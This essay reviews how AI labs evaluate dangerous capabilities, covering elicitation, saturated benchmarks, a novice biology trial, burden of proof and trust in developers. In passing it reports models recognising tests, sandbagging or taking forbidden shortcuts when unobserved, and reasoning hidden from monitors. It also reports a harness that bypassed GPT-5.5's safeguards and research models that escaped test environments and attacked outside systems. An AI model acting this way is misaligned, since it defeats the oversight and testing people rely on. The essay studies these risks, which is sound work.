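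In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) consider a poor score on a biology benchmark a good sign that a model adds little risk, and a high score highly ambiguous. This seems to contradict Barnett and Thiergart, but the two papers discuss different kinds of test. The benchmarks are quizzes on laboratory methods, and knowledge of these is one of many things that a weapon-maker needs. A model that lacks it probably can't help much, while a model that has it may or may not be able to. In a full demonstration of the dangerous act, success shows that the model is dangerous, but failure doesn't show that it is safe. A developer can therefore have a model that passes the quizzes but has failed, or never attempted, anything like the full demonstration, and be unable to tell from these results whether the model is dangerous.

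### Weak elicitation

Project Naptime's result with GPT-4 Turbo is an extreme case of a common problem. OpenAI uses the word "harness" for the software around a model, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that let the model carry out a task. A harness that retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes with a simpler harness. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness kept the important parts of the model's earlier work as the task grew longer.

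Test scores also depend on the token budget. In AISI's network simulation, a tenfold larger budget improved performance by up to 59%. If a score is still rising with the budget, OpenAI recommends that testers describe it as a lower bound for the harness and budget they used. It also wants them to report the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate may not protect anyone if attempts are cheap. A model that succeeds one time in fifty at $20 an attempt costs about $1,000 per success, which many criminals could afford.

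OpenAI asks outside testers to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, because ordinary users are likely to do the same. This is a sensible minimum, but a determined attacker can do more. AISI's testers used Codex to build a custom harness that kept one method of bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards working across a series of malicious hacking requests.

### Proxy tasks

Testers can't ask a model to help them make a real biological weapon, so they test it on tasks they think resemble the dangerous one. If a model answers 60% of a set of security questions correctly, it will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but that inference doesn't extend to a real attack, which is not drawn from the set.

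The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the world. In one example, models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Multiple-choice tests can instead overstate a model's abilities, because models sometimes reach the right answer by a shortcut that would not work elsewhere.

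Common benchmarks contain no proxy for some dangers. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists as sources of systemic risk. Of the questions relevant to the list, an average of 61.6% concerned a tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or carry out AI research on its own.

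The zero is weaker evidence against testing than it may seem, because the six benchmarks include tests of general knowledge, social bias and common sense, which were not designed to detect a model escaping control. Leading developers run dedicated tests for such dangers. The study does show that a regulator could not rely on the familiar public scores, and that a developer that publishes only those scores has given no information about loss of control.

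### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their results can no longer be used to distinguish a model slightly past a danger threshold from one far beyond it. Ho and Berg found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated quickly. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 but clearly above them by mid-2025. Of the three benchmarks that developers used most, only the Virology Capabilities Test still left room for higher scores. Its questions cover troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and expert virologists average 22.1% on those in their own specialities.

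Even a hard test can saturate if someone makes it easier. OpenAI gave its o3 model a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. The test's designers recommend a harder version in which a model has to find every correct choice. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that o3 scored 44% on this version and o1 scored 35%.

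### Capability that belongs to the whole system

A model's safety, like its ability, depends partly on its tools, instructions and user. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that a result in one format did not predict the size of the difference. A developer that tests a model on its own and then sells it as an agent has not tested the system its customers will use.

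Rules that attach a threshold to "the model" leave out the harness, tools, safeguards and budget used in the test. A result should name all of these along with the model version, and a large change to any of them is a reason to test again. Few developers could test every combination that their customers might build. They can at least test the strongest plausible one, although someone may soon build a stronger one.

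In biology, a model's effect also depends on who uses it. An expert may notice a wrong answer that a novice would follow, so the same model may help the expert and mislead the novice.

### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on that work, in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

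A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. If it does change its behaviour, the worry is that it will deliberately underperform on tests of ability, which is known as sandbagging, or behave well on tests of conduct only because it expects someone to be watching.

The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model showed clear signs of awareness in 52% of these samples but still answered correctly almost every time. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in ordinary use, and found that all six did worse in the tests.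 Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

A newer model may be more sensitive to signs that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used an obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, an effect that large in one model makes a good result on a conduct test hard to trust.

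Testers have two main defences against sandbagging. They can train a copy of the model on the task, which should make it show what it can do, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this works only where humans can supply good examples. Such training cannot reveal a kind of attack that no human has thought of. Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to underperform, but this defence is weakening. In AISI's tests, according to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models that AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

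### The biological case

Anthropic's early policy required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Claude 3 Opus had stayed below even Anthropic's most cautious biological thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. It described the step as precautionary because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, though it had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

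Ho and Berg asked whether the evidence justified that decision. They reviewed what eight developers had published about biological testing and found that four had reported no tests. Anthropic had done the most, with ten tests of Opus 4, but its report was hard to interpret. In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and the level for "significant additional risk" appeared to be five times that, or 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic had published neither the scale nor the marking scheme. The tests also largely ignored manual skill and access to a laboratory, which sceptics consider the main obstacles. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that a model could help an amateur make a weapon, but that they made it plausible enough to largely justify the precaution.

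Little had changed nine months later. Anthropic (2026) gave biology as its example of the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not support a strong argument that the risk was high either. The company had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

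Anthropic did not name its trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) fits the description and was published six days before Anthropic's statement. Its funders include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs. Whether or not it is the same trial, it shows why even a careful study can fail to settle whether a danger threshold has been crossed.

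The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Both groups had four hours of training in using such models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was a common laboratory tool. Assessors did not know who had used AI.

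| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result, in the first row, shows no benefit from the AI models. The last row combines the evidence from every task, using a statistical model the researchers chose after seeing the data. It suggests a modest benefit, with an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at least a little. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

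The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups because fewer people finished the core tasks than its designers expected. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. It would also need a great deal of laboratory space.

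Weak elicitation may have hidden some of the benefit. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since later models, better tools or more practised users might increase the benefit. On the other hand, participants already had a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

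The trial's upper limit of 2.62 makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models improved a novice's chances on a typical task by more than about that factor. This would be fairly reassuring if the threshold were a fivefold improvement, but it would not settle whether models had crossed a threshold of 1.5. "Significantly help" could mean either, so some of the ambiguity comes from the threshold, and developers could reduce it by choosing a number.

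The timing was harder to fix. The trial took almost eight months from the first session to publication, as long as the whole safety buffer in the illustrative case of a developer with one month to spare. Participants gained access to GPT-5 partway through and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Claude Opus 4.5 was already out by the time the results appeared.

### Whether the science can mature in time

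Defenders of evaluation can reply that the field is young and that many of these faults have known remedies. Reporting is the easiest to improve. STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, lists what outsiders need to know to judge a result. Reed and colleagues applied it to three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, those for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of 16 of the 23 criteria was met, in full or in part, by at least one report, so each company could improve by copying the others. No report met the remaining seven, which include fully describing elicitation and saying what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong. Better reporting would have exposed the puzzle of Opus 4's fivefold threshold, though it would not by itself have produced a better trial.

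A more ambitious remedy is to say what a score is supposed to measure. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is an inference about ability and depends on a theory that evaluators usually leave unstated. The usual theory comes from human testing and treats a score as ability plus random error, which averages out over many questions. For AI models they propose something closer to this:

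**score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error**

Adding more questions reduces only the random error. If testers phrase every question the same way and always run the model with the same settings, those choices can bias the result however long the test is.

The choice of theory also affects which model looks more dangerous. Suppose making a weapon requires five skills. A model that scores 100% on four and zero on the fifth averages 80%, while one that scores 70% on all five averages 70%. The second may be more dangerous despite its lower average, because it offers some help at every stage. Jo and Wilson describe models of ability, borrowed from educational testing, that can account for skills that are all essential. Developers would still have to know which skills are essential and what other help an attacker has.

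Evaluators are also getting better organised. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems over two years. In 2026 AISI released parts of its research software for others to use and agreed to share good practice with Australia's institute. Hsu and Arnesen are starting to directly track the gap between tests and ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but most of that evidence comes after the release decision.

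More realistic tests can also create new dangers. AISI gave agents internet access in a hacking test so that they would have a real attacker's tools, and in a few runs they acted against real people outside the exercise. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work at the end of September. Limiting internet access makes tests safer, but it may also make them less realistic.

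The main argument against the science maturing in time is that the field may fall behind even as it improves. Testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, while the cost of computing had soared (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues judge that reliable testing before release became harder over the year to February 2026, because models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them.

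Developers could use slow laboratory trials to calibrate quick tests. Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months. If several trials showed how much a model with a given quiz score helps people with laboratory work, developers could estimate the danger of a new model in days. The quick tests would have to be hard enough that models don't all score near the maximum, and the relation would have to hold for models unlike those in the trials. Tracking every step of the work, as Hong and colleagues did, would also yield more information from the same number of volunteers. No developer has yet shown that such a calibration works, but it seems the most promising way to deal with trials that finish after newer models have replaced the ones tested.

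None of this would satisfy Barnett and Thiergart, who object to any test that infers ability from behaviour. They are probably right about models that might hide their abilities, where progress would have to come from examining the model's internal workings. Their objection is much less decisive for misuse by amateurs.

### What a decision needs from a test

Researchers who find no significant difference can report that and call for more research. A company deciding whether to release a model can't wait indefinitely for that research, and it may badly misread the finding. By convention, scientists try mainly to avoid claiming an effect that doesn't exist, but someone trying to prevent a catastrophe should worry more about missing a real effect.

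Suppose that a model counts as dangerous if it doubles a novice's odds of success, and that before the trial there is a 20% chance that it does. If the trial has a 36% chance of detecting the danger and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a finding of "no significant difference" lowers the 20% only to about 14%. With a 90% chance of detection, the same finding would lower it to under 3%. Christiano's 90% standard amounts to requiring the stronger trial.

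For governance, a mature test needs a known and tolerable rate of missed dangers for a stated attacker with a stated budget, but it need not measure exactly how capable a model is. Its results have to arrive while people are still using the tested model or one similar enough to it. The developer also has to say beforehand what each result will mean, including an inconclusive one. Otherwise people will interpret the result with a launch date in mind. Better measurement cannot settle who should bear the risk when the result is inconclusive, because that is a policy question.

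By this standard, tests of hacking are closest to maturity, because testers can check success automatically, repeat attempts cheaply and get results within days. This is not yet true of tests involving well-defended networks. Biological tests could reach maturity for novices if someone pays for larger trials and the calibration holds. Nobody can yet estimate how often tests miss dangers in a model that might deceive its testers, because that would require a set of deceptive models that the testers had failed to catch.

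## Who must prove what when test results are ambiguous

Two people can accept every number in a test report and still disagree about whether the company should release the model. Often they disagree about who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The prosecution bears it in a criminal trial, so a jury that is unsure of guilt acquits. When a regulator is unsure about a new medicine, it keeps the medicine off the market because the burden is on the manufacturer. The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which sets how much evidence is enough.

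When a test result is ambiguous, a developer or regulator can default to letting the model go ahead unless someone shows it is dangerous, holding it back until the developer shows it is safe, or letting it go ahead with extra safeguards while the question stays open.

### How one result supports different decisions

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new models have crossed a danger threshold. A test flags 90 of them, but it also flags 450 of the 900 safe models, as an easy quiz might. Only 90 of the 540 flagged models are dangerous, so a flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 17%. Of the 460 models that the test clears, 10 are dangerous, or about 2%.

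Suppose also that acting on a flag means delaying the model, and that a delay would prevent the harm completely. Acting is then worthwhile if

**chance of danger × harm > cost of acting**

If the chance of harm is one in six, a delay is justified only when the harm would be more than six times the loss from delaying. Someone who estimates the harm at 10 times that loss will want a delay and someone who estimates it at 5 times won't, even if both have read the test correctly.

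| Harm, as a multiple of the cost of a delay | No test | Model flagged (1 in 6) | Model cleared (1 in 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
| 10 | Toss-up | Delay | Proceed |
| 100 | Delay | Delay | Delay |

This test can change a person's decision only if they put the harm at between 6 and 46 times the cost. People who fear human extinction are far above that range, and people who think the fears are overblown are probably below it. This is a problem for the coalition argument of 2023, which needed both groups to let the same tests decide. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim replies to such complaints that even bad evaluations give some information, and that the usual alternatives are vibes or letting the industry regulate itself. That is true for people within the range, but the test can't settle the dispute between those who disagree most,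 because they fall outside it.

A default can make the test irrelevant in the same way. Suppose that "showing danger" requires a probability of danger above 50%, and "showing safety" requires one below 1%. A flagged model has a 17% chance of being dangerous and a cleared one has a 2% chance, so neither result meets either standard. Every model goes ahead if the burden is on those who fear it, and none does if the burden is on the developer. It would take four flags from independent tests to pass 50%, or two independent clearances to get below 1%, and tests that share the same kind of questions and blind spots are not independent.

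The 10% starting figure is also open to dispute. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. They are right that the starting figure matters a great deal. Someone who starts at 1% is still below 2% after a flag, while someone who starts at 50% is at 17% even after the test clears the model, the same figure the person in the example reaches after a flag. But the developer still has to decide whether to release the model in the meantime, even if nobody names a figure.

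Safeguards can bring some of these people together. Suppose they cost a fifth as much as a delay and prevent 70% of the harm. The expected losses for a flagged model, counting the cost of a delay as 1, are then:

| Harm | Proceed | Add safeguards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 5.2 | 1 |

The two people who disagreed about a delay should now both choose safeguards, which are the best option if the harm would be between about 1.7 and 16 times as bad as a delay. Above that range, the 30% of the harm that gets through makes safeguards worse than waiting. The compromise also depends on the safeguards preventing the other 70%. If they prevented only 20%, they would never be the best choice, so somebody still has to prove how well the safeguards work.

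### The complaint that evaluations put the onus on the public

In his 2026 post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to ControlAI, calls evaluators subordinates of the AI companies and accuses them of reversing the burden of proof. When asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 whether AI was going to ruin everything, Alfour said the most likely answer was yes.

The post's argument doesn't depend on such a gloomy forecast, though. Leading experts warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, yet they disagree about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to make AI safe. Alfour takes this disagreement as a sign that the field has not established its basic facts. He argues that when experts in such a field warn of extinction, their disagreement is enough reason to stop, and that a company that wants to continue should have to prove "beyond a shadow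 of doubt" that its research will not kill everyone.

Evaluators, by Alfour's account, make the opposite assumption, that companies may carry on until a third party shows that a specific system is dangerous. This leaves the public to prove the danger through nonprofits and government agencies. The evaluators also admit that they can't establish safety. Alfour quotes AISI's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

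The public is badly placed to carry this burden if Alfour is right. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of the extinction risk or of what preventing it would take, while AI policy groups act as if the problem were persuading them. One reader of the post on evaluations, who thought the post overstated its case, argued that telling people who don't follow AI that a certain model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe may leave them more complacent than they should be.

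Alfour is right that under the usual if-then commitment, a test that finds nothing lets the company continue. But this follows from the rule rather than the test, and a different rule could use the same test but make the company stop unless the results show safety. No test could meet the standard he proposes. Even two independent clearances in the example leave about a 0.4% chance of danger, which is a good deal more than a shadow of doubt. His demand therefore amounts to a ban on the research he has in mind, which is what ControlAI wants for superintelligence.

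Another reader replied that the law, not the evaluators, had put the burden of proof on the public. In common-law countries people may generally do what no law forbids, so anyone who wants AI regulated has to persuade legislators first. This shows that the evaluators didn't move the burden, but it doesn't show that the public should bear it.

The same reader offered American drug law as a model for shifting the burden of proof. Companies could once sell almost any medicine. A 1938 law required them to submit evidence of safety, but they could start selling a drug if the regulator did not object in time. In 1962, after public outrage over thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was safe and effective and to wait for approval. Each stage built on institutions created in earlier ones, and the reader expects evaluations to be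 part of that groundwork for AI.

Drug regulation shows that the burden of proof can shift, but the change took decades and a disaster. Thalidomide harmed thousands of children, and Congress was still able to learn from it. People who think the first AI catastrophe may leave nobody able to legislate can't rely on reform coming after a disaster. The defenders' best answer is to try to finish shifting the burden before one happens.

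### Making the developer argue for safety

Safety cases are the main proposal for putting the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer's argument doesn't persuade the regulator, the system doesn't go ahead. The developer must defend its evaluations as evidence, along with evidence about its security, its monitoring and the limits it puts on use.

Barnett and Thiergart want safety cases to state the assumptions behind the tests. *Declare and Justify* lists several, including that the developer has thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks resemble the dangerous ones, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Under the proposal, development would halt if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the developer could not adequately justify these assumptions.

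The worked example, which assumed that the test catches 90% of dangerous models, shows why the second condition matters. If weak elicitation means that it catches only 50%, the test flags dangerous and safe models equally often and is no better than tossing a coin. A developer that trusted the 90% figure would believe a cleared model had a 2% chance of being dangerous when the true chance was still 10%. The test result would not reveal the mistake, so finding it would require someone to check where the 90% came from.

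Assumptions about future models are even harder to justify. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described predicting a model's abilities before training as "a fun guessing game". *Declare and Justify* concludes that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so a strict regulator who adopted the proposal today would probably halt frontier development. People who already want a halt won't see a problem with that, but those who supported if-then commitments as a way to postpone the argument about a halt will feel that Barnett and Thiergart have reopened it.

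However, a regulator could apply the proposal in part. A developer might be able to justify its assumptions about misuse by amateurs but not its assumptions about a model that could be hiding its abilities. The regulator could then allow limited release but forbid further training.

Karnofsky has also come to support safety cases, but for different reasons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), written from inside Anthropic after Karnofsky led the rewrite of its policy, reassesses the thinking of 2023. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would reach early enough to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. Karnofsky instead expects developers to spend a long time in a "grey zone", which Anthropic calls the zone of ambiguity. Karnofsky also thinks policymakers were less willing than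 the original idea assumed to treat AI as dangerous until someone proves it safe.

If that appetite appeared, Karnofsky would recommend an "FDA-inspired regime", after the US drug regulator. The law would require developers to show that risks are low. It would name the topics they had to address but let them choose how. Karnofsky prefers this to a list of required safeguards because nobody yet knows what should be on the list for the most capable models. Anthropic understands moderately well how to keep novices from misusing a model, but knows much less about what would give high assurance against anything more advanced.

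This is close to what Barnett and Thiergart propose, and the two proposals now differ mainly in how much proof they require. Karnofsky concedes that developers may be able to offer only an educated guess about the risk from superintelligent systems. A regulator that took the comparison with medicines seriously would reject such a guess, and Karnofsky's regime would then stop the same models as Barnett and Thiergart's. If the regulator accepted the guess, the developer would carry the burden of proof in name only. The same difficulty arises with the European Union's code of practice, under which developers are to proceed only after judging the risks acceptable.

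### When the demand for evidence causes delay

Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to get, since developers hold much of it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A company therefore has a good reason not to look for dangers if the public must prove them and the company has no duty to investigate.

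Casper and colleagues criticize the call for "evidence-based AI policy". California Governor Gavin Newsom appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed the 2024 bill SB 1047. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued more carefully that if policymakers want highly committal policies, the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen had ties to AI companies that their article did not disclose. That is a fair criticism of the article, but it doesn't make its principle wrong.

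The paper compares such calls with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' long campaigns for more research. S. J. Green, who had helped run one of those campaigns as head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is more useful as a warning about motives than as a guide to ambiguous tests. By the mid-1960s the tobacco industry was denying strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence that AI models help novices make weapons is thin. The comparison also leaves out cases in which the doubters were right.

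The paper more usefully distinguishes between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate but not decisive reason to postpone substantive rules. They think poor understanding is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing understanding. They list 15 such measures, none of which requires anyone to prove a particular danger first.

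Better evidence could make a flag less ambiguous in the worked example. If incident reports and outside assessments helped testers cut false alarms from 50% of safe models to 10%, a flag would raise the chance of danger to 50% instead of 17%. The result would then change more people's decisions.

Critics of the list may call it burdensome, or fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. The paper argues that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, and that any stricter rules would result from the information persuading policymakers. The second argument is stronger, because someone who wants policy to follow evidence can hardly object when evidence changes policy. But process rules take time to work, and a developer with a flagged model needs to know what to do with it in the meantime.

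### The three defaults applied to one model

A model can show dangerous biological knowledge on every quick test even though nobody has connected the model to any real-world harm. Claude Opus 4 was roughly in this position in 2025.

If those who fear a model must prove that it is dangerous, the developer releases it and waits. This works well for harms that are common and individually small, such as bad medical advice, because a few months of use will reveal them, but it works badly for rare catastrophes. If a dangerous model would lead to a visible attack in one year out of twenty, and we start with a 17% chance that a model is dangerous, a year without an attack would lower that chance only to 16%. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a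 failure rate as high as 28%.

If the burden of proof is on the developer, it can no longer use its easiest argument, that the model doesn't know enough to help. It could run a laboratory trial, but the model might be obsolete before the results came in. In the example, five out of six flagged models are safe, and their users, including medical researchers, would have to do without them during the delay. The developer's best chance may be to argue that its protections are good enough even if the model is dangerous. A regulator that accepts this argument in effect adopts the third default, with the burden still on the developer.

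Anthropic chose safeguards for Opus 4, which seems the best of the three responses for this kind of model. Safeguards are also much easier to test than a model's ability to help a novice make a weapon. Measuring that ability takes a large trial, whereas testers can attack a filter thousands of times and count how often they get through. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's policy led it to make its models harder to misuse for weapons, but is unsure whether this was worth all the effort. A commenter on the post guessed that about ten hours of work would defeat the safeguards on basically any model, but admitted spending only about five hours on the subject. If the commenter is right, the safeguards prevent much less than 70% of the harm from a determined attacker, and the case for adding them instead of waiting is weaker.

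Safeguards also make it harder to learn whether the model was ever dangerous. A year without an attack could mean that the model was harmless or that the safeguards worked. A company that adds safeguards "while uncertain" needs to say what evidence would let it remove them, what would make it withdraw the model, and when it will next decide. Otherwise the precaution may become permanent without anyone having shown that it is needed or sufficient.

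The third default helps least with the most serious threats. A filter on users' questions is useless once someone has published or stolen the weights, and it does little about a model that acts against its developer during training, when there may be no outside user to block. Until developers can show that their safeguards work on such a model, they and their regulators must choose between the other two defaults. For that threat, Alfour, like Barnett and Thiergart, has the stronger argument about where the burden of proof should lie, since a mistake could be impossible to correct and only the developer can examine the model before it is finished.

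## How far developers and their evaluators can be trusted

Only the developer can examine an unfinished model, so everyone else depends on what the company decides to test, report and show to outsiders. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for the disclosure but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified the incidents.

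Trusting a developer means trusting it to test competently, report the results honestly, interpret them fairly and let outsiders check. A critic can doubt one of these and accept the rest. A critic who thinks a company's staff are honest but bad at drawing out a model's abilities would want the company to hire better testers. Another may admire the tests but suspect that managers interpret every ambiguous result in the company's favour. Better testers wouldn't fix that, but having people outside the company interpret the results might.

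### What companies publish about their tests

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by June 2025. The most common fault was that a report gave high scores and drew a reassuring conclusion without explaining how the scores supported it. For example, OpenAI's o3 came close to the maximum on one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it didn't explain how it knew that they couldn't already do so.

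Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge without human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three simulated networks it used for testing. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well. Yet Anthropic concluded, without giving a clear reason, that Opus 4 had no dangerous hacking ability.

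The conclusions may still have been right. DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, and Stein-Perlman acknowledges that the companies may have had good reasons they didn't publish. But readers had to take the conclusions on trust, and the companies mostly didn't say what result would have changed their minds.

Some evidence also suggests that developers' testing can be weak. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests but had scored 0.51 in METR's. The newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests. The gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was therefore ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models, although Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

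Google DeepMind at first gave its model one attempt at its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. Real users can usually try again, and retries can easily raise a success rate this much. A model that succeeds 15% of the time on a single try will succeed at least once in eight independent tries about 73% of the time (1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73).

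Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were visible, so they can't show how good the average test was, and they are now a year and a half old. Manheim, who defends evaluations as much better than policy without evidence, shares the complaint about disclosure, saying that many AI firms release too little for policymakers to understand what the firms tested.

### Pressure on the people who interpret results

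In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes interpreting evaluation results at Anthropic. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds, for weapons or automated AI research, would have required the company to pause or slow down even if its rivals did not. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach such abilities within two years. Karnofsky thought a declaration could be extremely damaging to the company and do the public little good, and felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". There was similar pressure to say the safeguards were on track.

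Karnofsky was giving a personal view. He doesn't think that Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls, and he describes no result that anyone changed. His account also isn't purely an admission against interest, because it makes the old thresholds look harmful and so supports the policy rewrite he led. Still, few people were better placed to notice the pressure, and it's hard to see why it would be weaker at companies that have said less about it.

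Part of the pressure came from the policy's strictness. The more a bad result would hurt a company, the more reason the company has not to find one, so rules with real consequences make self-reported results less trustworthy. Karnofsky wants to lower the stakes. Anthropic's new Risk Reports describe the level of risk without triggering an automatic pause, whatever that level is, and he expects this to make honesty easier. Someone who wants to keep the consequences can instead conclude that the company shouldn't interpret the results itself.

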